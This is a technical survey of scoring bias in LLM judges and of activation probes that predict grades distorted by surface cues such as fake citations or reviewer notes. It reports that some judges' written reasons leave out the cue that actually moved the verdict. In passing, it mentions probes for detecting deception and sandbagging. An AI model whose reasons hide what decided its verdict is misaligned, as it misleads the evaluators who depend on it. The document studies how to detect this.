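# Predicting biased grades from an AI judge's internal activations

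## What is a biased grading decision, and why look inside the model for it?

A large language model can both write text and grade it. Given a question and a set of instructions, the model either scores one answer or picks the better of two. A model in this role is called a judge, and its score or choice is called the verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats scoring and pairwise comparison as the two established forms of judging.

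AI judges became common because human graders are slow and expensive. Several public tests for comparing chatbots, including MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, get their results from a judge, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, note that judges are also used to build new benchmarks and select training data. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists two more uses, content moderation and the training of reward models, whose scores steer a new model during training. A biased judge in a benchmark ranks some models in the wrong order. The damage lasts longer when the judge is used in training, because the new model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

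### The matched-pair test

Not every wrong grade is a biased one. A judge may score one faulty proof too high and a sound one too low, with no pattern to the errors. Scoring bias is a systematic change in the verdict when only a surface cue changes, and a surface cue is any feature of the input that should not affect the verdict. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, turn this into a test. Write s(x) for the score that the judge gives to input x, and T for an edit that preserves the facts and the logic of the answer. The judge is unbiased with respect to T if

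E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where E stands for the average over many inputs. The original and the edited version form a matched pair.

One of their examples starts from a commonsense question. A man lies on soft moss and looks up at the trees, so where is he? The answer under review reasons that moss and trees usually occur in a forest, and it picks "forest", which is correct. The second version repeats that answer word for word and adds a note at the end, according to which 19% of previous reviewers rated the response as high-quality. If answers with such a note get lower scores on average than the same answers without it, the judge has a scoring bias. (Whether a sensible grader might give the note some weight is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

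The test is useful because nobody has to know what score the forest answer deserves. A systematic difference between the two scores is enough to show bias. For pairwise comparison, the simplest matched pair is the same two answers in the opposite order, and an unbiased judge picks the same answer both times. Some researchers use a stricter design and put the cue on an answer they know is wrong. For example, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for authority bias by attaching fabricated citations to incorrect answers, so a verdict that shifts towards one of those answers is also wrong.

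### The main biases

Six biases come up again and again in this literature:

- Position: the judge favours whichever answer stands in a particular slot.
- Length: a longer answer scores higher although it is no better.
- Authority: a citation or learned reference raises the score, even an invented one.
- Majority opinion: a claim about what most other people thought moves the score.
- Stated author: a label such as "GPT-4" or "human expert" moves the score.
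- Self-preference: the judge scores its own output above equally good output from elsewhere.

Ye and colleagues count twelve biases, including sensitivity to emotional tone and to being told that someone has polished the answer. The list is probably open-ended. Lai and colleagues automated the search for more. In their method, one model rewrites wrong answers in various ways, and the program keeps every kind of rewrite that raises the judge's error rate on a test set. Starting from seven known biases, they confirmed 14 more for the judge Qwen3-8B and 48 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Any rise in errors counted, which is a low bar, but the rewrites raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than random guessing.

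The strength of the familiar biases depends heavily on the judge and the material. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026. Length had almost no correlation with the verdict for any of them (below 0.011), in sharp contrast to reports from 2023. The study measured position bias as the distance between one slot's share of wins and one half, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it showed an order effect on 908 pairs and chose the second slot in both orders on 794 of them. Averaging can also hide order effects, because a judge that leans to the first slot on some pairs and to the second on others scores near zero. Counting reversed verdicts avoids this. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four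 judges compare summaries in both orders, with no option to call a tie, and the swap reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts.

Self-preference shows why the matched pair matters. A model may score its own work highly because the work is good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, which removed any trace of writing style, and then score their own and one another's selections. Seven of the ten gave their own selections the higher average, but this gap largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. When the researchers added labels, the same selection scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale under "your own selection" than under "another language model", regardless of which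 model had made it.

### How far the scores move

The rest of the subject builds on effect sizes measured by Xu and colleagues. They took 4,500 questions from nine public benchmarks, collected answers from a pool of six models, and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven kinds of cue. This gave 31,500 favourable and 31,500 unfavourable versions. Seven judges scored them from 1 to 10 under a strict prompt that reserves scores of 7 and above for exceptional answers.

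Unfavourable cues lowered the mean score by 0.85 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and by 0.36 for GPT-4.1, the least affected of the seven judges. The largest drop was 0.94, for Qwen3-14B. Relative to the ordinary spread of scores, the drop was a little over half a standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B and about a third of one for GPT-4.1. Favourable cues had little effect on average, adding 0.24 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 for GPT-4.1. These averages overstate the gain because they omit two of the seven kinds of cue, whose favourable versions lowered the score. With all seven included, the gain for Llama-3.1-8B falls to 0.07.

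The breakdown for Llama-3.1-8B, whose mean score without any cue was 5.84 over the full set of questions, is more informative than the averages:

| Cue | Unfavourable version | Change | Favourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | few reviewers approved | −1.56 | most reviewers approved | −0.46 |
| Author's identity | "known extremist" | −0.94 | member of a well-regarded group | −0.19 |
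| Authority | "citation needed" marks | −0.79 | invented reference | +0.02 |
| Length | terser wording | −0.60 | wordier wording | +0.16 |
| Revision | "raw AI output" | −0.57 | "carefully revised" | +0.77 |
| Stated source | "GPT-2" | −0.38 | "GPT-4" | +0.01 |
| Tone | emotional wording | −0.07 | scholarly wording | +0.17 |

A note saying that most reviewers liked the answer lowered its grade by almost half a point. Only the claim that the answer had been carefully revised clearly raised the grade. The top of the scale can't explain why praise does so little, because the mean grade is between 5 and 6, which leaves plenty of room for an increase.

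Individual cases vary widely around these averages. The unfavourable majority note lowered scores by 2.46 points on one set of commonsense questions and by 1.03 on a set of biomedical ones, and many answers kept their score despite a cue. An evaluator who knows that unfavourable cues lower a judge's scores by 0.85 points on average still cannot tell which grades are affected. The most resistant judge in the experiment, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so the figures do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

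### Why the judge's own words are not enough

An AI judge often gives no explanation that could be checked for signs of a distorted grade. The default prompt in Xu and colleagues' experiments demands a single whole number and forbids anything else, which is a cheap and common way to run a judge at scale. Asking for reasons first did little to reduce the distortion. When GPT-4.1 had to reason step by step before scoring, unfavourable cues lowered the grade by 0.35 points, compared with 0.36 without the reasoning. Under a more lenient prompt, the loss was larger with reasoning (0.86 points) than without it (0.75).

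A judge's written reasons might expose its bias, even if they do not remove it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. They drew 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday factual questions, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair they added invented labels for the two texts. The six kinds of label covered the source (human, expert, language model or unknown), the date (1950 or 2025), and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped, and had to give its choice and a short reason each time.

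The researchers then measured the verdict shift, which is the change in how often the first text wins when the labels are swapped, and the share of the judges' reasons that mention the label. Across judges and label families, the shift averaged about 18 percentage points on the factual questions and 23 on the stories. The reasons mentioned the label in about 10% of cases on the factual questions and 2% on the stories.

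The second figure covers all the reasons, including those for verdicts that no label had moved, where there would be no label effect to mention. Cases where a label moved the verdicts substantially but the reasons never mentioned it are stronger evidence. On the stories, exchanging the labels "1950" and "2025" moved Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 71 points, and none of its reasons referred to the date. On the factual questions, GPT-4o's verdicts moved by 18 points between "expert" and "unknown source", and none of its reasons mentioned the label.

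On the factual questions, however, the author's education appeared in 76% of Qwen3's reasons and 58% of Gemma's. Ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons there, although that label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points, which is indistinguishable from noise with 100 pairs. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any judge and never appeared in the reasons. A judge's reasons can therefore include a cue that had no detectable effect and omit one that decided the verdict. The experiment was small and the judges are now old. Its template also put the choice before the reason, so the reasons were presumably after-the-fact accounts, and a judge that reasons first might reveal more. Even so, reading the reasons would not be a safe way to audit these six judges.

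That leaves the matched-pair test, which works well in a laboratory but poorly on live grading. To test a new answer, the evaluator has to guess which cue is biasing the grade and produce a version without it. Order is the only cue that anyone can swap mechanically, and checking it still doubles the number of judgments.

### What there is to read inside the model

The remaining option is to examine the computation that produces the verdict. A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word such as "forest" is usually one token, and a long or rare word splits into several. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer below and computes new ones. The numbers a layer computes for a token are that token's activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each computes 4,096 numbers per token. In the example of the forest answer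 with its note, the last token before the score therefore has about 131,000 activations.

Xu and colleagues take their readings at that last token, which is a good place to look because its activations can draw on all the text before it and so may reflect the answer and the note together. The model also computes the first token of its output from the final layer's activations at this position. If the judge gives its score straight away and the note lowered that score, the note's influence must have passed through those 4,096 numbers, whatever explanation the judge might write afterwards. A simple method may still fail to detect that influence. Only people who run the model themselves can use this approach, because a company that sells access to a closed model normally returns text, not activations.

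The usual method is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, with weights 0.5 and 1 and a constant of zero. The activation (2, −1) gives a sum of 0, or a probability of 50%, while (3, −0.5) gives a sum of 1, or about 73%. Training finds weights that give high probabilities to examples with the outcome of interest, such as a distorted verdict, and low probabilities to the rest. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, a probe can classify its training examples perfectly by chance, so its accuracy is meaningful only on questions that weren't used in training.

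Researchers mostly report that accuracy as AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other. If a probe assigns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three distorted verdicts and 0.5 and 0.2 to two sound ones, the distorted verdict has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of warnings that are right can be higher or lower than 83%, because it depends on the evaluator's threshold for a warning and on how common distorted verdicts are.

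Position bias is a simple example of the whole procedure. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small open judges compare 534 pairs of answers in both orders. Between 32% and 50% of the verdicts reversed, depending on the judge. The first verdict was less reliable on those pairs, agreeing with the reference answer only 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% on the others. They then trained probes to predict the reversal from the first run alone, using activations from just before the verdict. On questions outside the training set, the AUC ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B.

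Some of that predictive power was available without the activations. A predictor built from the judge's stated confidence, the margin between its two options, the difference in length and the choice itself reached 0.51 and 0.78 for the same two judges. The probe's advantage was moderate, between 0.06 and 0.11 across the four judges. The probe also worked on different material, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.85 on MT-Bench without retraining. Shaik and colleagues claim only that the probe predicts biased grades, since a probe can find a pattern that the model doesn't use.

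## How is a predictor of biased scores built from activations?

Shaik and colleagues train one probe on all the activations of a single layer. Xu and colleagues build their predictor in two stages. They first look for a bias direction, a direction in activation space along which inputs move when a surface cue changes the score. They then train a small classifier on each input's position along that direction at every layer. A direction is a list of weights, 4,096 of them for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. An input's position along it, called a projection, is a single number, the weighted sum of the input's activations.

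### Making the matched pairs

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine public benchmarks, which cover school mathematics (GSM8K), school science (ARC-Challenge), graduate-level science (GPQA), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU), biomedical research (PubMedQA), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA), social reasoning (SocialMaze) and social stereotypes (BBQ). For each question, a model drawn at random from the pool of six wrote one baseline answer. They then produced fourteen altered versions of each baseline answer, two per cue. Ye and colleagues had already automated alterations of this kind to measure the twelve biases they studied.

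A fixed template is enough for four of the cues and leaves the answer's wording unchanged. The stated source goes before the answer, and the notes about other reviewers, revision and the author's identity go after it. The other three cues need a language model. For authority, the model keeps the prose and inserts citation marks. The forest answer gets either an invented reference to "Allen, 2011" or two "citation needed" marks and a note that no source supports the claims. For length and tone, the model rewrites the prose. In the emotional version of the forest answer, the moss is "wretched" and the forest "miserable".

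A lower score would be fair if the rewrite made the answer worse. To check for this, six graduate students in computer science compared 250 length pairs and 250 tone pairs on a five-point scale, where 3 means equal quality. Their ratings for overall quality averaged 2.94 for length and 2.97 for tone, and a statistical test ruled out an average difference of 0.3 points or more. Equal quality is less certain for individual pairs, since the students rated the rewritten answer below the original in 6.3% of the ratings for length and 5.2% of those for tone.

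### Recording the activations

Xu and colleagues run every version through the judge once and store each layer's activations at the last token before the score. Their main case is Llama-3.1-8B, but they do the same for Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They also try averaging the activations over the whole prompt, which gives similar results but noisier directions.

The judge always outputs its most probable token, so an input gets the same score on every run. Any score difference within a pair therefore comes from the alteration. The researchers drop outputs that contain no readable score, which make up about 2.6% of Llama's outputs.

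The formal description of the method includes both the question and the answer, but the published prompt has a slot only for the answer. If the judge saw only the answer, it had less information than most graders do, and the notes may have influenced its scores more than they usually would.

### Finding the direction of the shift

Many cues leave the score where it was. To find the bias direction, the researchers keep only the pairs whose score moved by at least 2 points in the expected direction. For an unfavourable cue, the condition is

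s(x_base) − s(x_cue) ≥ 2,

where x_base is the input with the unaltered answer and x_cue the input with the cue. For each of these pairs, and at each layer separately, they subtract one activation from the other:

d = h(x_cue) − h(x_base).

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. This removes most of the effect of the question's topic and the quality of the reasoning, and leaves the effect of the cue.

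Adding the note changes the activations because the input now mentions reviewers, and it may also change them in whatever way lowers the grade. Keeping only the pairs with large score drops does not separate these two changes, because every such pair contains both. Comparing notes that lowered the score with notes that left it unchanged would help separate them. Xu and colleagues do not make this comparison at this stage because, in their view, a pair with an unchanged score contains no scoring failure to explain.

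The next step is to summarise many differences d₁, …, dₙ as one direction v. The researchers do this in three ways:

- Mean: v = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n.
- Geometric median: the v that makes the sum of the distances ‖dᵢ − v‖ as small as possible.
- First principal component: the v of length 1 that makes the sum of (v·(dᵢ − d̄))² as large as possible, where d̄ is the mean difference.

They then rescale every result to length 1, so that it records only a direction.

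A toy example with two activations instead of 4,096 shows how the three behave. Suppose a cue changes the activations of one answer by (2, 1) and those of another by (4, 1). The mean difference is (3, 1). Dividing it by its length, √10 or about 3.16, gives the unit direction (0.949, 0.316).

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the mean difference is the single shift that carries one member of each pair to the other with the smallest average squared error. Squaring the errors also makes the mean sensitive to outliers. If a third, outlying pair has the difference (3, 31), the mean becomes (3, 11), which points almost straight up. The geometric median of the same three differences is about (3, 1.6), close to the two ordinary pairs, because doubling an outlier's distance does not increase its pull on the median. No simple formula gives the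 median, so a program starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the differences, giving more weight to those near the current guess.

The first principal component is the riskiest of the three because it captures how the differences vary rather than what they share. In the toy example, (2, 1) and (4, 1) vary only in the first number, so the component is (1, 0), still close to the mean direction. If the differences were (3, −1) and (3, 3), the mean would again be (3, 1), but the component would be (0, 1) and would miss most of the shift. If all the differences were identical, there would be no component. Im and Li found that this problem occurs in practice when they steered a Llama chat model by adding directions for seven behaviours to its activations. For all seven, the mean difference changed the model's answers more reliably than the principal component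 did. For one behaviour they plotted, the component was nearly perpendicular to the actual shift.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) fit equally well. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, chooses the sign that gives the positive examples the higher average projection.

These risks seem to have mattered little for Llama's layer 25. Xu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the principal component and the mean, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Their implementation notes describe computing the component after subtracting the mean difference. If so, the pairs must vary mostly in how far the cue moves them, like (2, 1) and (4, 1), and less in the direction it moves them.

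### Fitting a boundary instead

The other way to get a direction is to ignore the pairing and find the flat boundary that best separates two groups of inputs. The direction is perpendicular to that boundary. One group is the baseline inputs, and the other is the inputs that lie unusually far from them and have an unfavourable cue that lowered the score by at least 2 points.

"Far" here refers to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is given the ordinary spread of the data:

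D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

Here μ is the average baseline activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose the baseline inputs have a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, with no correlation. A point 2 units from the average in only the first number is at distance 1, which is ordinary, while a point 2 units away in only the second is at distance 4, which is very unusual. The researchers keep the inputs whose distance exceeds that of 90% of the baseline inputs.

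This distance is hard to estimate well. A covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has more than eight million distinct entries, and the study has at most 4,500 baseline answers to estimate them from. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. The paper specifies shrinkage for one of its boundary methods but mentions no remedy for the distance.

Linear discriminant analysis, the boundary method that uses shrinkage, chooses the v that maximises

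(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v),

where S_B describes the spread between the averages of the two groups and S_W the spread within them. With two groups, the solution is proportional to S_W⁻¹ times the difference between the averages. Take the shift (3, 1) again and suppose that within each group the first number has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each part of the shift by its variance, 9 and 1, gives (0.33, 1), or (0.316, 0.949) as a unit direction. The cue moves the first number three times as far as the second, yet the discriminant relies mainly on the second because the first is so noisy. The choice pays off. The group averages are 1.41 standard deviations apart along the discriminant and only 1.10 apart along the mean direction.

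The method assumes that both groups have a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026, *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*). This assumption is doubtful here because the researchers selected one of the groups for being far from the other.

Logistic regression makes no such assumption. It fits the probability of belonging to the biased group,

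p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and adds a penalty on large weights. The bias direction is w rescaled to length 1. Inputs near the boundary or on the wrong side of it have the most influence on the fit. The penalty makes the result depend on the scale of each activation, so *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* first gives every activation a mean of zero and a variance of one. Xu and colleagues list their penalty and class weights but no rescaling of this kind.

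A linear support vector machine looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. With the groups coded as y = 1 and y = −1, it minimises the sum of

max(0, 1 − y(w·h + b))²

over all inputs, again with a penalty on the weights. An input well clear of the boundary on the correct side adds nothing to this sum. A handful of borderline cases can therefore turn the whole direction.

All three boundary methods may give a direction that differs from the one in which the cue moves the activations, as the discriminant did in the toy example. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes the same problem for logistic regression. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it, the fitted direction may differ from the direction of truth. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested image-recognition networks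 by inserting features such as a timestamp into images and observing the true shift in activations. Classifier weights separated images with and without the feature better than the difference between the group averages did, but that difference was closer to the true shift at every layer tested.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the goal of separating the groups from that of finding the shift that turns one member of a pair into the other. The results on Llama fit this distinction. At layer 25, the mean, the geometric median and the principal component have cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with one another, and the three boundary directions have similarities of at least 0.91. Between the two families, the similarity is only 0.55 to 0.65, an angle of 49 to 57 degrees. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so chance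 doesn't explain the overlap. Xu and colleagues take it as a sign that both families converge on a common axis. But the mean and the discriminant in the toy example have a similarity of 0.60 because one of the two numbers is noisier than the other.

There may be no unique bias direction. Naowarat and colleagues used short biographies to look for gender information in BERT, an older language model. Logistic regression and a concept-erasure method found different parts of the activation space, and a classifier could predict gender from either part as well as from the full activations. A claim about a judge's bias direction should therefore name the method used to find that direction.

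### From a direction to a prediction

When the predictor is in use, an answer arrives without an unaltered partner. Nothing can be subtracted, so the predictor has to project the activation itself. Suppose a new input has the activations (2, 2) in the toy example. Its projection on the mean direction is

2 × 0.949 + 2 × 0.316 = 2.53.

A logistic function turns this value, 2.53, into a probability. If training gives a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −3, the sum is 1.5 × 2.53 − 3, or about 0.8, which the function converts to a 69% chance of a lowered score.

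Everything that the subtraction removed is now back in the data. An input may have a high projection because of its topic or its style, with no cue present. This is a good reason to prefer boundary directions for prediction, since the methods that find them take ordinary variation between inputs into account. The actual predictor uses two of them, the discriminant direction and the logistic regression direction, at every layer. For Llama, that makes 64 projections per input, and a second logistic regression combines them:

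p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + Σ (aₗ·uₗ + cₗ·wₗ).

The sum runs over the 32 layers, uₗ and wₗ are the two projections at layer l, and training sets the weights aₗ and cₗ and the constant b. Each projection is itself a weighted sum of activations, so the result is one linear probe over all 131,072 activations. But the final stage has only 65 numbers to learn, which leaves far less room for memorising the training examples. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, compares several designs of this type, which compute one score per layer and combine the scores with a logistic regression.

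The list of features includes only one direction of each kind per layer, so the predictor presumably uses directions fitted to all seven unfavourable cues together. A separate direction for each cue would fit that cue more closely, but an evaluator would not know which direction to apply to a new answer.

Xu and colleagues also built a more elaborate predictor with 24 features per layer. Eight describe the input's position relative to the two boundary directions, including its projection and its perpendicular distance from the line. Two are the Mahalanobis distance from the baseline inputs and a standardised version of it. Ten are projections on the principal components of the baseline activations, which mostly reflect differences between ordinary inputs. The last four are simple statistics such as the activation's overall size and variance. Across 32 layers, this makes 768 features. They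 discarded those that barely varied, then removed the least useful of the rest in batches, leaving about 120.

The predictor is a set of boosted decision trees that takes these features as input. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of threshold tests, such as whether the projection at layer 25 exceeds some value and, if so, whether the Mahalanobis distance at layer 10 does too. Boosting trains up to 800 such trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can use combinations of features that a weighted sum can't express. They can also pick up patterns that occur only in the training benchmarks, which affects their accuracy on new ones.

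### Two things to predict

A predictor can be trained on these features for two purposes. Cue detection distinguishes baseline inputs from inputs with an unfavourable cue, regardless of how the judge scores them. Outcome prediction predicts whether the judge will give an answer a lower score with the cue than it gave the same answer without it. The threshold for a lowered score is 1 point, to let the predictor catch small drops. The threshold for the pairs that define the bias direction is 2 points, so that the direction is found from clear cases.

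Suppose the judge gives the forest answer a 6 without any note. The treatment of the version with the unfavourable majority note then depends on its score:

| Score with the note | Used to find the bias direction? | Label for cue detection | Label for outcome prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | cue present | not lowered |
| 5 | no | cue present | lowered |
| 4 | yes | cue present | lowered |

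Only outcome prediction is useful to someone who wants to know which grades to distrust. It is also the harder task, because the predictor must distinguish notes that change the grade from notes that don't.

How much harder depends on a detail that the paper leaves unclear. It describes the "fair" class as inputs that ultimately receive a fair score, without specifying whether the unaltered answers belong to it. If they do, a predictor can get part of the way by noticing that an input contains no note at all. One remark in the paper points to this reading: the predictor is said to have to learn both that a cue is present and that its effect is large enough to lower the score. (The paper also codes a fair score as 1 and a lowered one as 0. This makes no difference to the AUC as long as the predictor's output uses the same coding.)

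The label is one-sided, so an answer whose score rises after an unfavourable note counts as fair. It also takes the judge's first score as the standard, even if that score was wrong. A drop of 1 point on a whole-number scale may have little to do with the cue's meaning. If the judge was about as likely to give a 5 as a 6, any extra sentence might have changed the score. A neutral note, such as the date of the answer, would show how often that happens, but the study did not include one.

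The most important restriction is that the outcome label requires two scores, one for the answer with the cue and one for the same answer without it. Researchers have both because they added the cue themselves. An ordinary answer that is wordy or full of citations has no version without the cue, so it has no label. An evaluator can still run the trained predictor on such an answer, but cannot check the prediction or retrain the predictor on live grading in the same way.

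Position bias is easier to label. Shaik and colleagues run the judge a second time with the answers swapped and see whether the verdict changes, which works for any pair of answers. To check that the reversals came from the order, they also repeated 100 comparisons without changing anything. No verdict changed for any of the four judges, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge. The label does not show whether a judge generally favours one slot or reacted to something in that particular pair.

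### Training and test questions

Every answer exists in many nearly identical versions, and a predictor trained on one of them could recognise the others. Xu and colleagues therefore keep all versions of a question in the same data split.

The paper also holds out three whole benchmarks, SocialMaze, BBQ and GPQA, and takes all its training questions from the other six. It gives the split as 45% for training, 15% for tuning and 40% for testing. Applied to the six alone, these shares give 1,350 questions for training, 450 for tuning and 1,200 for testing. Adding all 1,500 questions from the held-out benchmarks brings the test set to the 2,700 that the paper reports, which implies that the split does apply within the six. Each answer has seven unfavourable versions, so the training questions yield 9,450 altered inputs.

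The held-out benchmarks are a demanding test for at least one cue, the note that the author is a "known extremist", because its average effect is much larger on two of them than in the training data. The note lowered Llama's scores by 1.86 points on SocialMaze and 2.03 on BBQ, but by only 0.55 to 0.77 on the six training benchmarks. To check whether the result depended on the choice of held-out benchmarks, the researchers also retrained the predictors with five other sets of three held-out benchmarks.

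The training and test answers contain the same seven kinds of cue, made with the same templates and rewriting instructions, and the same six models wrote the underlying answers. The held-out benchmarks therefore test whether the predictor works on new subjects, but not whether it would respond to a kind of cue absent from its training data.

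## How well does the predictor forecast lowered scores?

Xu and colleagues report accuracy for one judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Cue detection is close to perfect, with an AUC of 0.97 on the test questions, which is unsurprising because several of the cues add nearly the same sentence to every answer. Predicting the outcome is harder. On the whole test set, the boosted trees reach 0.839, and the linear predictor, with its 65 learned numbers, does slightly better at 0.854.

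Those two figures pool questions from the six training benchmarks with questions from the three held-out ones. Separating them changes the picture:

| Outcome predictor | Tuning questions | Test questions, familiar benchmarks | Test questions, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, bias-direction projections only | 0.883 | 0.869 | 0.821 |
| Boosted trees, all features | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.751 |
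| GPT-4o-mini, reading only the text | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.624 |

The trees win on familiar material and lose clearly on new material. The linear predictor gives up about 0.05 when the subject changes, and the trees give up 0.15. (The main text of the paper calls 0.85 the linear predictor's in-domain result, but according to the appendix that figure covers the whole test set.)

Retraining with five other sets of held-out benchmarks gave similar results. Across all six sets, the linear predictor's AUC on unseen benchmarks ranged from 0.798 to 0.832 and the trees' from 0.732 to 0.764, and the gap was about 0.07 each time. But the sets overlap a good deal. SocialMaze and BBQ are each in five of them, while the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and the exam benchmark MMLU are in none. It is unknown how well the predictor would do on mathematics if its training data contained none.

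### Why the simpler predictor transfers better

Xu and colleagues attribute the trees' errors on unseen benchmarks to the extra features. Besides the bias-direction features, the trees receive projections on the principal components of ordinary answers, which mostly reflect topic and style. In the training data, the unfavourable majority note lowers scores much more on commonsense questions than on biomedical ones, so a tree fits the data better if it learns one threshold for inputs that resemble commonsense questions and another for the rest. On an unseen benchmark, an input may resemble commonsense questions for some unrelated reason, and the tree then applies the wrong threshold. The linear predictor can't adjust its use of one projection in this way, because it gives each projection the same weight whatever the values of the others.

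The paper's ablations suggest that the features only partly explain the drop in AUC. With only bias-direction features, the trees' AUC still fell by 0.087, from 0.918 on the tuning questions to 0.831 on the test set. A logistic regression on principal components, which are supposedly tied to topic, fell by only 0.034, from 0.871 to 0.837. Both test figures include familiar benchmarks, so the losses on unseen ones were probably larger. Still, the trees' flexibility seems to lower the test AUC more than the choice of features does. Trees also extrapolate badly. Once a projection passes the highest threshold they learned for it, a further increase doesn't change their estimate, whereas the linear predictor's estimate keeps rising.

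Work on other tasks shows the same trade-off. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on three small models to recognise correct answers to trivia questions. On test questions from the same dataset, a small neural network beat every linear probe at every layer from the tenth upwards. *Activations as Features* (2025) used activations to grade essays on assignments absent from the training data. Linear probes beat a small neural network for all three models tested. The network did about as well as the linear probes on overall quality and content but much worse on the other traits.

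A small predictor's accuracy depends on which inputs it uses. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise deception in role-play, then tested them on other kinds of deception. With all 4,096 activations of one layer, the AUC was 0.71 on false reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. With about 15 principal components chosen using labelled examples of the new task, it rose to 0.93 and 0.83. These scores are upper limits, because such examples would not normally be available. Choosing the same number of components by variance alone did far worse. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they represented, without labelled examples, the AUC was 0.88 and 0.66.

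Matched pairs could be another way to find dimensions that transfer, since subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes most of what is specific to a question. In Xu and colleagues' data, however, this seems to improve prediction only a little.

### What the bias directions add

The paper offers three pieces of evidence that the geometry of bias drives the predictions. Trees that receive only the Mahalanobis distance from ordinary answers reach an AUC of 0.711 on the test set. Trees that receive only the bias-direction features reach 0.831, close to the full version's 0.839. In the full version, the bias-direction features account for 62% of the feature importance, which is the share of the trees' total improvement that comes from tests on those features. The Mahalanobis features account for about 19%, as do the principal components and simple statistics combined.

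From the second comparison, the researchers conclude that the bias directions account for roughly 95% of the predictor's performance. By the same reasoning, the rival features account for 86%, since trees with only principal components and simple statistics reach 0.792, which is 86% of the full version's margin over guessing. The two shares add up to far more than 100% because the features overlap heavily. When two features carry the same information, the trees may use either, and the importance goes to whichever one they use.

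Among the linear predictors, the bias directions reach an AUC of 0.854 on the test set and the principal components 0.837. The 0.017 advantage is small for a method that requires matched pairs, score differences and two fitted boundaries at every layer, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the projections lowers the AUC to 0.834. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a plain probe on all the activations of one layer, like the one Shaik and colleagues used for position bias, which would have been informative.

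### The comparison with text

All the activation-based predictors do much better than the text-based detector, which has an AUC of 0.63. Xu and colleagues infer that the signal is much cleaner in the activations than in the text. Their experiment can't support this conclusion, because the predictors and the detector differ in training as well as input. The activation predictors were trained on thousands of labelled examples of what lowers this judge's scores. The text detector is GPT-4o-mini, prompted to say whether a language model would probably give the answer a degraded score, with no training examples and no information about the judge, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers averaged the detector's AUC over 15 runs (three wordings of the prompt with five random seeds each), which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't correct for the difference in training.

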